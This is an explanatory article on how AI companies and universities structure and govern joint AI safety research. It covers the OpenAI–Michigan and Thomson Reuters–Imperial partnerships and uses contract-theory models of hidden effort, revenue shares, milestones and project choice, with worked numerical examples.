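# How AI companies and universities govern joint AI safety research

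## What is a joint AI safety research partnership, and what does each side want from it?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often study its risks with university researchers. A company may pay for a professor's project, open a laboratory on a campus, contribute to a grant fund, or let outside researchers use its models for free. The partners must agree on who picks the topic, who sees the data, who may publish, and what happens if one wants to leave.

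The scope of AI safety research is not sharply defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives a broad definition that covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, including work on biased algorithms and misinformation. Many technical researchers use the term more narrowly, mainly for alignment, which in practice means making sure that AI behaves as intended, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

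A joint research partnership is an agreement in which a company and an academic group both contribute people, money, data, models or computing to shared research. Such agreements are much older than today's AI. *Business-Science Research Collaboration under Moral-Hazard* (Pereira, 2007), an economic analysis of these agreements, cites a US register of research joint ventures. In that register, 3 of 50 ventures had a university partner in 1985, and 133 of 913 had one in 2003.

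### The main forms

Partnerships differ in what passes between the partners and in who makes the decisions. The table gives the typical pattern for each form.

| Form | What passes between the partners | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored project | Company money, sometimes with data or model access, for a defined piece of work in a university group | Both sides agree on the topic at the start; the academics run the work |
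| Joint laboratory | Staff, students, data and computing from both sides, over several years | Directors from both sides, usually under a steering committee |
| Pooled fund | Money from several companies, governments or charities, which research teams apply for | The body that runs the fund |
| Grant of model access or computing | Free or cheap use of models or machines, with little or no company staff time | The company decides who gets access; the academics choose the question |

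Real agreements mix these forms. The Alignment Project, for example, is a pooled fund that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says is worth over £27 million. Access grants involve the least collaboration, and some hardly count as joint research, since the company may never speak to the people using its credits.

### OpenAI and the University of Michigan

In March 2025 OpenAI committed $50 million to NextGenAI, a programme with 15 institutions, including Harvard, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) describes the sum as a mix of research grants, computing funds and access to models. It doesn't give each institution's share, which would average about $3.3 million but may vary. By July 2026 OpenAI was counting the programme as part of $250 million of research funding through 2027, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic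 Researchers*.

It is easier to find out what kinds of support Michigan gets than how much. The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* lists credits for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' own software send requests to a model. It also lists research grants for faculty, a framework for joint projects with OpenAI, and money for computing that the university can spend with a provider of its choice. That choice makes Michigan's researchers less dependent on OpenAI for computing than for models.

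The call for proposals that Michigan issued that spring, reproduced in the grants database Granted AI, shows most clearly who decides. A committee of Michigan faculty and staff was to draw up a shortlist and discuss it with OpenAI, and the two would then choose the winners jointly. One criterion was how well a proposal used the collaboration, including access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Faculty could ask for up to $50,000 or up to $100,000 for a 12-month project. The university expected to fund five of the smaller grants and two of the larger, for a total of at most $450,000 in general research money in the first round, with computing funds and credits on top. Overheads came out of the same awards at a rate of 56%, so a $50,000 grant left roughly $32,000 for research.

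Safety was a small part of the Michigan agreement. The call was open to every area of AI, and work on making AI "safe and beneficial" was one item under societal implications. The agreement is therefore useful evidence about how a company and a university share decisions, but weaker evidence about safety research.

Drepaul reported in *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education* that Michael Wellman, the computer scientist who leads the partnership at Michigan, expected the first projects to run for about a year and hoped for further rounds. Neither partner's announcement gives the partnership's overall length or Michigan's total funding. The announcements also don't cover who owns the results, whether OpenAI may read papers before publication, or how either side could end the partnership.

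### Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London

Thomson Reuters sells software and information to lawyers, accountants and other professionals, and owns the Reuters news agency. In December 2025 it announced a joint laboratory with Imperial College London, the Frontier AI Research Lab, which the partners formally launched on 18 May 2026 (Langley, 2026, *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*). The agreement runs for five years. Thomson Reuters (2025) promised "guaranteed multi-year funding" but gave no figure.

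Safety is more central here than at Michigan. The partners name safety, reliability and the social effects of AI as the lab's main concerns. Ntumba's *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*, written for the university, gives a more detailed list of topics, which includes agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks independently), evaluation, human oversight of workflows, the future of work and access to justice. This is not purely a safety lab either, since the list also includes "advancing frontier AI capabilities".

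Both sides contribute people and resources to the lab. Imperial provides its high-performance computing cluster, and Thomson Reuters provides some of its content as research data. The director, Alessandra Russo, is a professor at Imperial. One associate director, Jonathan Schwarz, is head of AI research at Thomson Reuters and holds a visiting chair at Imperial. The lab's steering committee appointed the other associate director, Felix Steffek, a law professor at Cambridge.

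Imperial College London's *Join us for a PhD* offers about a dozen places with 42 months of funding, and students can have supervisors from both Imperial and Thomson Reuters. The lab's co-directors and manager shortlist candidates, who then apply to the university's computing department in the normal way. The first student is already a lead research scientist at Thomson Reuters. The lab hopes to enrol most of the group by October 2027. A student who starts then would have funding until April 2031, weeks before the fifth anniversary of the launch. If either partner left early, some students would be in the middle of a doctorate, and the partners have not said whether the funding guarantee would cover them.

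The lab has already produced something for each side. Silverman reports in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access* that Thomson Reuters built a language model called Thomson for $40 million, starting from the open-source model Qwen and using techniques that came in substantial part from the lab. One technique dealt with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old skills while it learns new ones. The researchers trained the model hard on the new tasks and then blended its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with the original model's. They also looked for patterns of internal activity associated with unwanted behaviour and adjusted the weights to weaken those patterns. Thomson Reuters published a technical report on the research.

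The partners have promised "open publishing of results". Their announcements do not say whether Thomson Reuters may review papers before publication, who owns a jointly developed method, who sits on the steering committee (they mention only its power to appoint), or on what terms either side can withdraw. These terms matter most for understanding how the lab would handle a serious disagreement.

### What each side brings, and what it wants in return

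A company most obviously contributes what academics cannot get elsewhere, which in AI safety often means models, records of how people use them, large-scale computing, and engineers who know how the systems work. Academics bring research methods, students, and the freedom to spend several years on one question. They also bring independence from the company, which its own scientists cannot provide however good they are. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant to outside researchers, saying that no single organisation can ensure that very capable AI is safe and that some approaches can be pursued outside the leading laboratories.

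Companies and universities are rewarded for different things. Pereira models a successful project as an invention with market value for the firm and as a publication with scientific value for the university. Academics need publications for jobs, grants and reputation, and they need priority, the credit for reaching a result first. A company wants better products and a good reputation, and it usually wants to keep some of what it learns secret from competitors.

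In 2024, a university team wanted to build an AI negotiator using millions of real bargaining transcripts from an online marketplace. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, recount that lawyers spent months exchanging dozens of drafts of the agreement before any research began. The disagreement was mainly about what the researchers could publish and what the company could keep, rather than money or scientific scope. The first draft gave the company ownership of all results, software and methods from the research, including any general method the academics devised.

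This is one case, described by participants who were arguing for their own contract template. They write that such collaborations "routinely" fail to start but give no count. The project was also unrelated to safety, but the conflict they describe does not depend on the subject, because a company that has trained a model on private data has reason to guard it, and an academic who cannot publish gets very little out of the work.

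Safety research probably makes the conflict sharper in one respect. If a team discovers that a model fails dangerously, the finding may make an excellent paper but be bad news for the company that sells the model. The company has an interest in knowing about the failure, but may be less willing to see it published soon.

### How researchers in the field see it

For *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The study focused on research with human participants, such as experiments on how people react to chatbots, but relations with industry came up as one of the barriers and opportunities.

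Industry's research talent and its data from real use are a major attraction, according to the study, but trust is the difficulty. A policy manager at a non-profit complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look "extremely robust", and that people accept it because they assume the AI labs have the best scientists. An academic working on governance thought that companies wanting rigorous research should behave more like academics. Distrust also runs the other way. A technical student suspected that the AI safety community is somewhat prejudiced against traditional academia, based on the view that much of the good work has come from elsewhere.

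Universities also offer ethics committees. Several interviewees said that the lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits gets in the way of studies with human subjects. The policy manager's solution was to pay for student fellowships at universities and have the research done there.

The size of a grant can also steer a partnership towards certain kinds of safety research before anyone has discussed topics. One researcher had to give up an estimated $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. One of the larger Michigan awards, at $100,000, would pay for a third of that study or for more than 100 such papers.

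Interviewees favoured integrated partnerships between universities and industry over separate efforts, and Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could act as go-betweens and help arrange access to data. Of the 17 interviewees, 14 worked or studied in academia, two worked for non-profits and one worked for a company. The study is therefore good evidence that academics worry about commercial influence, but it provides little evidence about companies' concerns.

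### Effort and control

In all these arrangements, the partners' goals diverge, as the marketplace case shows, and neither partner can fully check how hard the other is trying.

A contract can require verifiable effort, which is work that an outsider such as a court could confirm. At the Imperial laboratory, an outsider could confirm that Thomson Reuters paid the stipends, or that Imperial provided time on its computing cluster. But much of what makes research succeed is hard to verify. A court could not easily establish whether a professor gave the joint project her best ideas or saved them for something else, or whether a company engineer explained the model's quirks carefully or just sent a manual.

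Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, the tendency to contribute less than a partner hoped for when nobody can verify the effort and others share the benefit. In insurance, for example, a driver with full cover may take less care. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language guide to the work that won that year's economics prize, traces the insurance problem to a conflict of interests combined with actions that the other party cannot perfectly observe. Teams face a similar problem, because members who split the proceeds may be tempted to rely on their colleagues' work. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a researcher with three projects and too little time will tend to favour the one that does most for her own career.

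Research partners will meet questions that their contract does not answer. For example, an experiment may produce an unexpected result, and the team must decide whether to pursue it or keep to the plan. A control right is the right to decide a matter that the contract leaves open, such as the research design or the wording of a paper. Control rights also affect effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the party with the right to decide can expect a better deal once there are results to share, so it has more reason to invest in the work, while the other party has less.

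## Why can a contract not simply require each side's best effort?

A promise by both sides to use their best efforts is hard to enforce, because much of the effort that matters can't be verified. A research agreement can still include the promise so that each partner knows what the other expects.

The university's scarcest contribution is usually a senior scientist's attention. She can attend every meeting and sign every report while leaving the thinking to a first-year student. If the project is to find out whether a model hides its reasons for an action, for example, someone has to read several hundred transcripts and notice that the odd behaviour in a dozen of them isn't a software bug. The scientist's timesheet would look the same whether or not she noticed this.

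The academics cannot directly observe how good or how candid the help from the company's engineers is. An engineer could answer every question accurately but never mention that customers use a version of the model with an extra filter, or that an internal team tried the same test last year and gave up. Candour is probably harder to check than hours worked, because the academics don't know what information the engineers have left out.

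### Why partners who share the benefit hold back

Suppose two partners split their project's earnings equally. If one of them worked an extra week, she would add £4,000 to those earnings but give up other activities worth £3,000 to her. The week is worth working, but she would receive only £2,000 of the benefit, so she doesn't work it, and the other partner makes the same decision for the same reason.

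A cleverer way of splitting the output doesn't solve the problem, as Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border (2004) goes through the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on that article. At the efficient level of effort, the burden of each partner's last bit of work equals the value it adds to the output. A partner will freely choose that level only if she receives all of that added value, so her pay must rise by a pound for every extra pound of output. With two partners, total pay would have to rise by two pounds for every extra pound of output, but a partnership that lives on its own output has only that one pound to share.

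Border calls this short argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and partners could agree on a rule with sudden jumps. The full proof covers those rules too. If output falls slightly short, nobody can tell who slacked off, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each partner. With n partners, the cuts would have to add up to about n times the lost output, but total pay can fall only by the amount lost.

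The partners can avoid this problem if they are willing to forfeit money. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus, large enough to make her effort worthwhile, if the team reaches the efficient output. If it falls short, no member gets anything, even though the team has produced something of value. An outsider has to keep whatever the members don't receive. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who don't do all the work themselves.

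A company and a university probably wouldn't use such a rule. Border's team always reaches its target if everyone works, but research can fail despite everyone's best efforts, and the rule would then punish people who had done nothing wrong. The threat also isn't very believable, since two partners with a half-successful result would rather divide it than hand it to a third party. An outside funder could instead add a reward for success, as public prizes do.

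Better measurement can also help. *Joint Production in Teams*, a later theoretical paper, shows that two partners can generally share all their output and still work efficiently if the output has more dimensions than their efforts have in total. Roughly, the partners can then tell from the pattern of what went wrong who caused it. If the professor contributes time and ideas, and the engineer time and candour, their efforts have four dimensions, so they would need at least five separate measures of output to meet this condition. A safety project that ends in one paper and one dataset probably has fewer.

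### Why it is risky to reward what one can count

A contract could instead reward something a court can count, such as papers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire. In the main version of their model, a worker has several tasks, and how hard she finds the work depends only on the total attention she gives them. Better pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others.

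Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. The reward for a measurable task should be weaker when the other tasks competing for a person's attention are harder to measure.

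Much of the work in joint safety research is hard to count. Researchers have to repeat a surprising experiment before they believe the result, write down what failed, and warn their partner when a test is easy to cheat. A contract that pays by the paper would probably produce more papers and less of this other work. Likewise, a company whose only measurable duty is to provide $100,000 of model credits can provide them promptly without explaining anything to the university.

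A fixed grant avoids this distortion if the academics want to do some of the work anyway, as most presumably do, but it gives them no reason to do more. In a talk that MIT Sloan summarised, Holmstrom advised low or no incentives for work that is hard to measure. He cited the Gulf oil spill as a case where excessive rewards for output may have led people to compromise on safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest ways to direct effort besides pay. An employer can make competing activities less attractive or forbid them, and should restrict outside work most when the main job is hardest to measure. A company could pay to release a professor from teaching, and a court could confirm that she was released. The company could also ask her to drop her other research, but her university would probably refuse. Another option is to divide the jobs by how easily they can be measured. Company engineers could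 maintain the testing software against firm deadlines, while academics on a fixed grant look for failures nobody has thought of.

### What hidden effort costs in Pereira's model

Pereira makes it possible to calculate the loss. The numbers in this example are for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Project type, from 0 (the company's favourite) to 1 (the university's favourite) | 0 |
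| Bf, Bu | Value of a success to the company and to the university when each has its favourite project | 1 and 1 |
| mf, mu | Value that each loses if the project moves all the way to the other's favourite | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| k | Weight of the company's effort in the chance of success; the university's weight is 1 − k | 0.5 |
| cf, cu | How quickly effort becomes costly for each side | 1 and 1 |
| ef, eu | The effort of the company and of the university | To be worked out |

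A success has a market value of VF for the company and a scientific value of VU for the university:

VF = Bf − mf·x

VU = Bu − mu·(1 − x)

A failure is worth nothing to either. The probability of success, p, is a weighted sum of the two efforts:

p = k·ef + (1 − k)·eu

Effort costs the company (cf/2)·ef² and the university (cu/2)·eu². Because effort is squared, each extra unit costs more than the last. Each side's expected gain is p times the value it places on a success, minus the cost of its own effort.

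Suppose that both efforts are verifiable. The contract can then set them at the levels that give the partners the largest joint gain, which is p·(VF + VU) minus both costs. One more unit of company effort raises p by k, and so adds k·(VF + VU) to the expected benefit. Its cost at the margin is cf·ef. Effort should rise until the two are equal, and the same steps give the university's effort:

ef = (k/cf)·(VF + VU)

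eu = ((1 − k)/cu)·(VF + VU)

If the university's effort is hidden, the academics choose it themselves. Another unit still raises p by 1 − k, but the benefit to them is only (1 − k)·VU, while the whole cost is theirs. They therefore stop earlier:

eu = ((1 − k)/cu)·VU

The formula no longer includes the company's value, VF. The company's hidden effort follows the same pattern, with ef = (k/cf)·VF.

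In the example the partners do the company's favourite project, so x = 0. A success is worth 1 to the company and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the university, or 1.6 in total. If both efforts are verifiable, each is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, and the probability of success is also 0.8. Subtracting 0.32 for each side's effort, the joint net gain is 0.8 × 1.6 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.64. The university's effort falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it is hidden.

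| | Company's effort | University's effort | Probability of success | Company's gain | University's gain | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both efforts verifiable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| University's effort hidden | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.285 | 0.515 |
| Both efforts hidden | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.47 |

Holding back raises the university's gain from 0.16 to 0.285, so an appeal to its own interest won't restore the missing effort. The company loses 0.25 but still prefers the partnership to working alone, which would bring it 0.125. The partnership therefore survives hidden effort in this case, but the partners lose about a fifth of what they could have gained together.

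The simple formula for p probably understates the problem in some projects. Under the formula, a project can succeed even if one side does nothing, but an interpretability project (one that tries to work out what happens inside a model) may be impossible without the company's engineers. If each side's work makes the other's more productive, then when one side does less, the other also has less reason to try.

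In Pereira's model, however, academics care only about the scientific value of the result. Some safety researchers also care about preventing harm to the public, so they would work harder than the formula predicts.

### A share of the revenue

Pereira's main remedy is to choose a project closer to the academics' interests. If the project stays where it is, the company can give the university part of its winnings instead. With a share t of the market value, the university's hidden effort rises to

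eu = ((1 − k)/cu)·(t·VF + VU)

In the example, a 20% share raises the university's effort from 0.3 to 0.4, the probability of success from 0.55 to 0.6 and the joint gain from 0.515 to 0.56. According to Pereira's Proposition 3.3, a share also lets the partners keep the project closer to the one they would choose if all effort were verifiable, because they have less need to use the choice of topic to motivate the academics.

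This improvement reduces the company's own gain from 0.23 to 0.16, and if the university's share went above about 28%, the company would do better alone. At that limit the joint gain is roughly 0.575, so the share recovers about half of the loss from hidden effort. The company could ask the university to pay in advance for a larger share, but a university that joined the partnership for funding is unlikely to agree.

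If both efforts are hidden, a share does even less, because it takes from the company's reward whatever it adds to the academics'. This is the problem Holmstrom identified. At 20%, the university's effort rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the company's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the probability of success stays at 0.4, as it would with any other share. The joint gain rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48, only because two moderate efforts cost less than one large and one small.

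A share of revenue can also make scientists more secretive. Pereira cites work by Zucker and Darby on leading bioscientists who collaborated with biotechnology firms. As the expected commercial value of their research rose and they received part of that value, these scientists shared their discoveries less with other scientists. This is a considerable drawback in safety research, where other developers may need the results.

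The larger difficulty is that many safety findings produce no revenue to share. Suppose the team discovers that a particular phrasing makes a model give dangerous instructions. The company has nothing new to sell, so the university's 20% share is worth nothing and its effort falls back to 0.3. The company may well benefit by avoiding an accident or a lawsuit, but nobody can show a court what an accident that never happened would have cost. A share in the model's general sales would be worse than no share, because the academics would lose money by finding something serious.

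### Milestone payments and annual fees

A milestone payment is a fixed sum due when the project reaches a defined stage, such as a working prototype. In *Shirking, sharing risk and shelving*, Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby (2009) analyse such payments in university licensing, where a firm buys the right to develop an academic invention. The inventor often has to help, but may prefer to do new research. A royalty on sales would give her a reason to help, but it would also make each sale less profitable for the firm, which would then sell less. A payment on technical success gives her a reason to help without reducing the firm's profit on each sale.

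Milestone payments are common. In a survey of 62 US university licensing offices used by Dechenaux and colleagues, 72% said they included milestones often or almost always. In a separate survey of 112 firms, respondents called milestones by far the most important payment term when the inventor's cooperation was critical. These surveys show that people who negotiate licences find milestones useful, but they do not measure how much extra effort the payments produce.

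In Pereira's example, a milestone payment of 0.2 on success would have the same effect on the academics as a 20% share, at the same expected cost to the company. But the company could pay it from any budget, so it might work for a safety finding that earns nothing. The partners would only need to define success in a way a court could confirm.

A contract cannot easily secure best effort through payment. A bonus for discovering a serious failure gives the university a reason to exaggerate, while a bonus for a model that passes gives it a reason to test gently. Paying on delivery of a report removes both incentives, but a poor report then earns as much as a good one.

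The best milestones for safety research are probably stages that don't depend on what the team finds. The company could pay when the academics finish a set of tests, or when a separate group has repeated the main experiment and got the same result. The second comes closer to paying for quality, but neither would reward a scientist for noticing that the agreed tests measure the wrong thing.

Annual fees deal with hidden effort on the company's side. A firm may license an invention and then "shelve" it because development costs more than expected or because it only wanted to block competitors. An annual fee gives a firm facing unexpectedly high development costs a reason to return the licence, and the university can then offer it to someone else. A firm that wants to block competitors may be willing to pay the fee. Dechenaux and colleagues find that a large upfront fee may be necessary to deter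 such a firm, and that a credible threat to take the licence back also matters. Of the licensing offices, 89% often or almost always charged annual fees, yet 18% volunteered that they had problems with shelving despite their best attempts to prevent it.

In safety research, the closest thing to shelving is when a company learns about a failure in its model and does nothing. An annual fee for exclusive rights wouldn't help much, since no other firm can repair that company's model. If the finding is embarrassing enough, the company might see the fee as a cheap way to keep it secret. But a fee could work much as it does for any other invention if the research produces a general technique, such as a better way to monitor what models do, because other developers could use it.

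### Working side by side

Instead of paying for results, the partners can try to make effort easier to see. Pereira argues that people who regularly work together can see more of what each side contributes. The drug company Amgen took this approach in a research agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that began in 1994. Amgen's head, Gordon Binder, credited the arrangement's success to regular joint work by the two sides' researchers, and warned against giving a university "a ton of money" and waiting for something useful.

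Pereira contrasts this with a 1998 agreement between the drug company Novartis and the University of California, Berkeley. Novartis paid $25 million over five years for access to a department's laboratories and discoveries, but the partners never defined a common project. A Berkeley administrator thought the deal was terrific for the university, and an outside academic thought it was bad for the company. Pereira's model would predict that outcome, although two people's opinions are weak evidence. The company could also have been disappointed however hard the academics worked, because the partners had no agreed goal.

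Supervision also has a cost. In the example, making the university's effort verifiable would raise the joint gain by at most 0.125, so supervision that costs more than that isn't worth having.

The fullest account of how partners supervise each other is in *The management of industry–university joint research projects* (Morandi, 2013). Morandi interviewed both sides in six mechanical engineering projects in northern Italy, which lasted between eight months and three years. Morandi found that the partners checked whether the work had reached its intermediate goals but didn't monitor each other's behaviour, because they weren't worried about opportunism. Many already knew each other. The contracts barred the academics from working with competitors during the project, and the company paid only once it had the planned outputs.

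Few of the projects placed one partner's staff with the other for a whole phase of the work. Morandi concludes that the high cost of doing so is justified only in particular circumstances, such as when the tasks are uncertain and each side constantly depends on the other, or when the company wants to learn by taking part. The tyre project, which relied mainly on mixed teams, was the most novel of the six, and the one in which the company said some of the original goals had become implausible during the work.

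The study is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it first appears. All six projects succeeded, so the sample would not include any partnership that broke down because one side stopped trying. Payment on delivery also suits a company that can specify the outputs it wants in advance. But the initial plans soon became obsolete in all six projects, and planning would probably be even harder for a team looking for unknown failures in a new AI model. The tyre project is the closest of the six to that situation, and its partners chose the expensive form of supervision.

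A company engineer who spends two days a week in the university's laboratory will soon know whether the professor is interested, but a court can't confirm it. The company can use this knowledge mainly to complain early, decline to renew the agreement or, if the contract allows, end it.

This arrangement is harder to maintain when the research produces a safety finding than when it produces a better tyre sensor. A company employee on the academic team learns of a dangerous failure as soon as the academics do, and her employer may want the academics to soften the finding before anyone has written it down. Joint supervision of doctoral students, as at the Imperial laboratory, raises a similar concern, because a student may hesitate to press a finding that embarrasses one of her supervisors.

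Academics working inside the company can better judge how candid its engineers are. But they would still see only the systems and records that the company opened to them, and they would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. If they found that the company had held something back, that agreement could prevent them from telling anyone outside.

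## How should the partners choose the project?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot reveals one customer's details to another. The professor it approaches would rather find out why language models memorise private data. They could agree to develop a test for leaks that works on any model, and try it first on the company's chatbot. The test would be less tailored than the company hoped, but the professor could publish the method, so she would have a reason to work on it herself instead of handing it to a student.

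Pereira's central result is that a concession like this can leave the company better off. If the academics' effort is hidden, moving the project towards their interests makes a success less valuable to the company but more likely, and the higher chance can outweigh the lower value. A court can confirm which topic the contract names, and an interesting topic still motivates academics when there is no revenue to share.

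### What a concession gains and costs

If both efforts were verifiable, the partners in the running example would choose the company's favourite project (x = 0). If they moved all the way to the university's favourite, the company would lose 0.5 for each success and the university would gain only 0.4.

Now suppose that a joint body chooses the project for both partners but can verify only the company's effort. The academics will set their own effort at 0.5·VU, so they will work harder on a project that interests them more. If S stands for the total value of a success, VF + VU, the joint net gain is

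joint gain = 0.125·S² + 0.25·VU·S − 0.125·VU²

In the example, S = 1.6 − 0.1x and VU = 0.6 + 0.4x. The joint gain changes with x at a rate of 0.25·(0.3·S − 0.5·VU). This rate is positive at x = 0 and falls to zero at about x = 0.78, so that value of x is the best choice.

| Project type (x) | University's effort | Total value of a success | Probability of success | Company's gain | University's gain | Joint net gain |
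|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (company's favourite) | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.55 | 0.230 | 0.285 | 0.515 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.58 | 0.160 | 0.369 | 0.528 |
| 0.78 (best for the two together) | 0.46 | 1.52 | 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.452 | 0.533 |
| 1 (university's favourite) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.531 |

As x rises from 0 to 0.78, the value of a success falls by about 5%, while its probability rises by about 11%. The joint gain improves only slightly, recovering about a seventh of what the partners lost because the university's effort was hidden. A revenue share could recover about half, so a company with something to sell may do better by sharing the proceeds.

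In this example, a project at x = 0.4 already provides about three-quarters of the improvement, so the partners would lose little by settling on a rough compromise.

The larger difficulty is that the improvement leaves the company worse off. At x = 0.78 it gains only 0.08, less than the 0.125 it could earn by working alone. It would need a side payment of at least 0.044 to take part, and about 0.15 to be as well off as it was at x = 0. The university could afford either, since the move raises its gain by about 0.167. The payment should be a fixed sum, because a payment due only on success would weaken the academics' incentive to work.

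The university could accept a smaller grant, charge lower overheads or contribute computing time instead of paying the company directly. If it can't do any of these, the partners can choose a project at about x = 0.57. The company would then gain slightly more than it would alone, and the joint gain would be 0.531, close to its maximum.

### When the project should move

Pereira gives two conditions for moving away from the company's favourite project. They apply when the company loses more per success from the move than the university gains, as in the example.

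A success must be valuable enough to the company, which is the partner that gives way. The measure of this is M0 = Bf/(Bu − mu), the company's value for a success at x = 0 divided by the university's. The condition is

M0 > mf/mu − 1

In the example M0 is about 1.67 and the limit is 0.25, so the example passes easily.

The academics' hidden effort must also matter enough. Pereira measures this by

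RU = (1 − k)²·cf/(k²·cu)

RU is high when success depends mainly on the university's effort, when that effort is cheap, or when the company's effort is expensive. The condition is

RU > (mf − mu)·(M0 + 1)/(mu·M0 − (mf − mu))

In the example, RU is 1 and the threshold is about 0.47. If k, the weight of the company's effort, rose from 0.5 to more than about 0.59, RU would fall below the threshold and the project should stay at x = 0.

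Academics who care more about the result need a smaller concession. If a success on their favourite project were worth 1.2 to them instead of 1, the best project would be at about x = 0.61 instead of 0.78. A company whose academic partners badly want to prevent harm may therefore be able to keep the project closer to its own needs.

If the company's effort is hidden too, the partners should instead stay at x = 0. An academic topic still encourages the professor, but it now discourages the company's engineers. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.78 would raise the university's effort from 0.3 to 0.46 but lower the company's from 0.5 to 0.3. The probability of success would fall from 0.4 to 0.38, and the joint gain from 0.47 to 0.43.

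With both efforts hidden, the threshold for RU becomes

RU > ((mf − mu)·M0 + mf)/(mu·M0 − (mf − mu))

This is about 1.18 in the example, just above the RU of 1, so a small change can alter which project is best. If k were 0.45, RU would be about 1.49 and the best project would be at about x = 0.21.

A company that contributes only money and computing credits has little effort it could secretly withhold, so it has good reason to defer to the university on the topic. But if the project depends on the company's engineers explaining candidly how they trained the model, the partners could lose that help by choosing a topic that bores the engineers.

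The exact figures depend on the simple formulas, but Pereira shows that the same effect exists under more general assumptions, as long as the extra effort is valuable enough to the other partner. The result assumes that the partners' interests don't change. Closely matched interests helped sustain Amgen's agreement with MIT in the 1990s, but in 2002 Amgen shifted its emphasis towards marketing, which raised serious doubts about whether the collaboration would last.

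### Evidence from British engineering

Pereira did not test the theory on new data but cited studies showing that companies and universities tend to collaborate on fairly fundamental research. Companies may have another reason to do this. The economist Nathan Rosenberg saw such research as a long-term investment that helps a company conduct and judge its own research.

*Research Output from University-Industry Collaborative Projects* (2011), by Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, gives a more detailed comparison from the UK. It covers 487 projects with grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main government funder of British engineering research. Companies contributed money or services to 187 of them. The economists found the articles from 2008 to 2010 that acknowledged each grant, and labelled them as applied or basic using a standard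 classification of journals.

In projects with companies, an average of 62% of the classified articles were applied, compared with 45% in projects without them. The partners' earlier publications also helped to predict the type of project. If the academics' past work was 10 percentage points more applied, the project's articles were about 8 points more applied, compared with only about 2.5 points for the same difference in the companies' past work. Banal-Estañol and colleagues suggest that this difference was because the universities valued the results more or the companies were more flexible.

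These figures are consistent with a compromise between the partners, but they don't show that hidden effort caused it. The study's theoretical model predicts a compromise even though it excludes moral hazard by design. In that model, a partner's loss grows with the square of the distance from its favourite project, so it loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it. Two partners would therefore still compromise even if they could verify all of each other's work. A better test of Pereira's explanation would be to compare similar partnerships that differ in how easily one side's effort can be verified, and check whether their topics differ too.

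Part of the gap also existed before the projects began. Academics who worked with companies had already published 63% of their articles in applied journals, compared with 55% for the others.

The more a project's company partners had published, the more articles the project produced. Projects whose company partners had published almost nothing produced about 0.74 fewer articles than projects without industry, a large difference when the average project produced 2.64. Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that working with about 80% of the companies in the sample reduced the number of articles. Their main estimate implies an even higher threshold, since the companies in a project would together need roughly 3,900 publications to make up that difference, and the average was about 1,300.

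This supports the view that a partner's contribution matters, but publications are a crude measure of what a company contributes. A large company may publish thousands of articles and still assign an engineer who has little interest in the project. The sample also left out projects that had produced no classified article, so it can't show how often partnerships failed completely.

### Choosing a partner as a way of choosing a project

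Partners can avoid much of the argument over topics by finding someone who already wants to do similar work. In *Endogenous Matching in University-Industry Collaboration* (2016), Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo studied who chooses whom. They used 5,855 project proposals to the EPSRC with start dates from 2005 to 2007, involving 2,411 academics at 40 universities. Of the proposals, 2,057 included at least one of 1,735 companies. They measured a team's scientific ability by the number and standing of its recent articles, and its type of research by the share of those articles in applied journals.

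An academic team and a company were 33% more likely to work together if both were more applied than the median, and 39.5% more likely if both were more basic. Pairs in the same quarter of their respective ability rankings were between 13.5% and 28.5% more likely to work together than pairs in different quarters. Shared interests mattered more than similar ability, and the most able academics tended to have partners whose interests were especially close to their own.

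Individual researchers mattered more than their institutions. Leading companies worked with leading universities only to the extent that those universities employed leading researchers. A company that wants help with a safety problem should therefore probably look first for researchers who already work on it and give less weight to the university's reputation.

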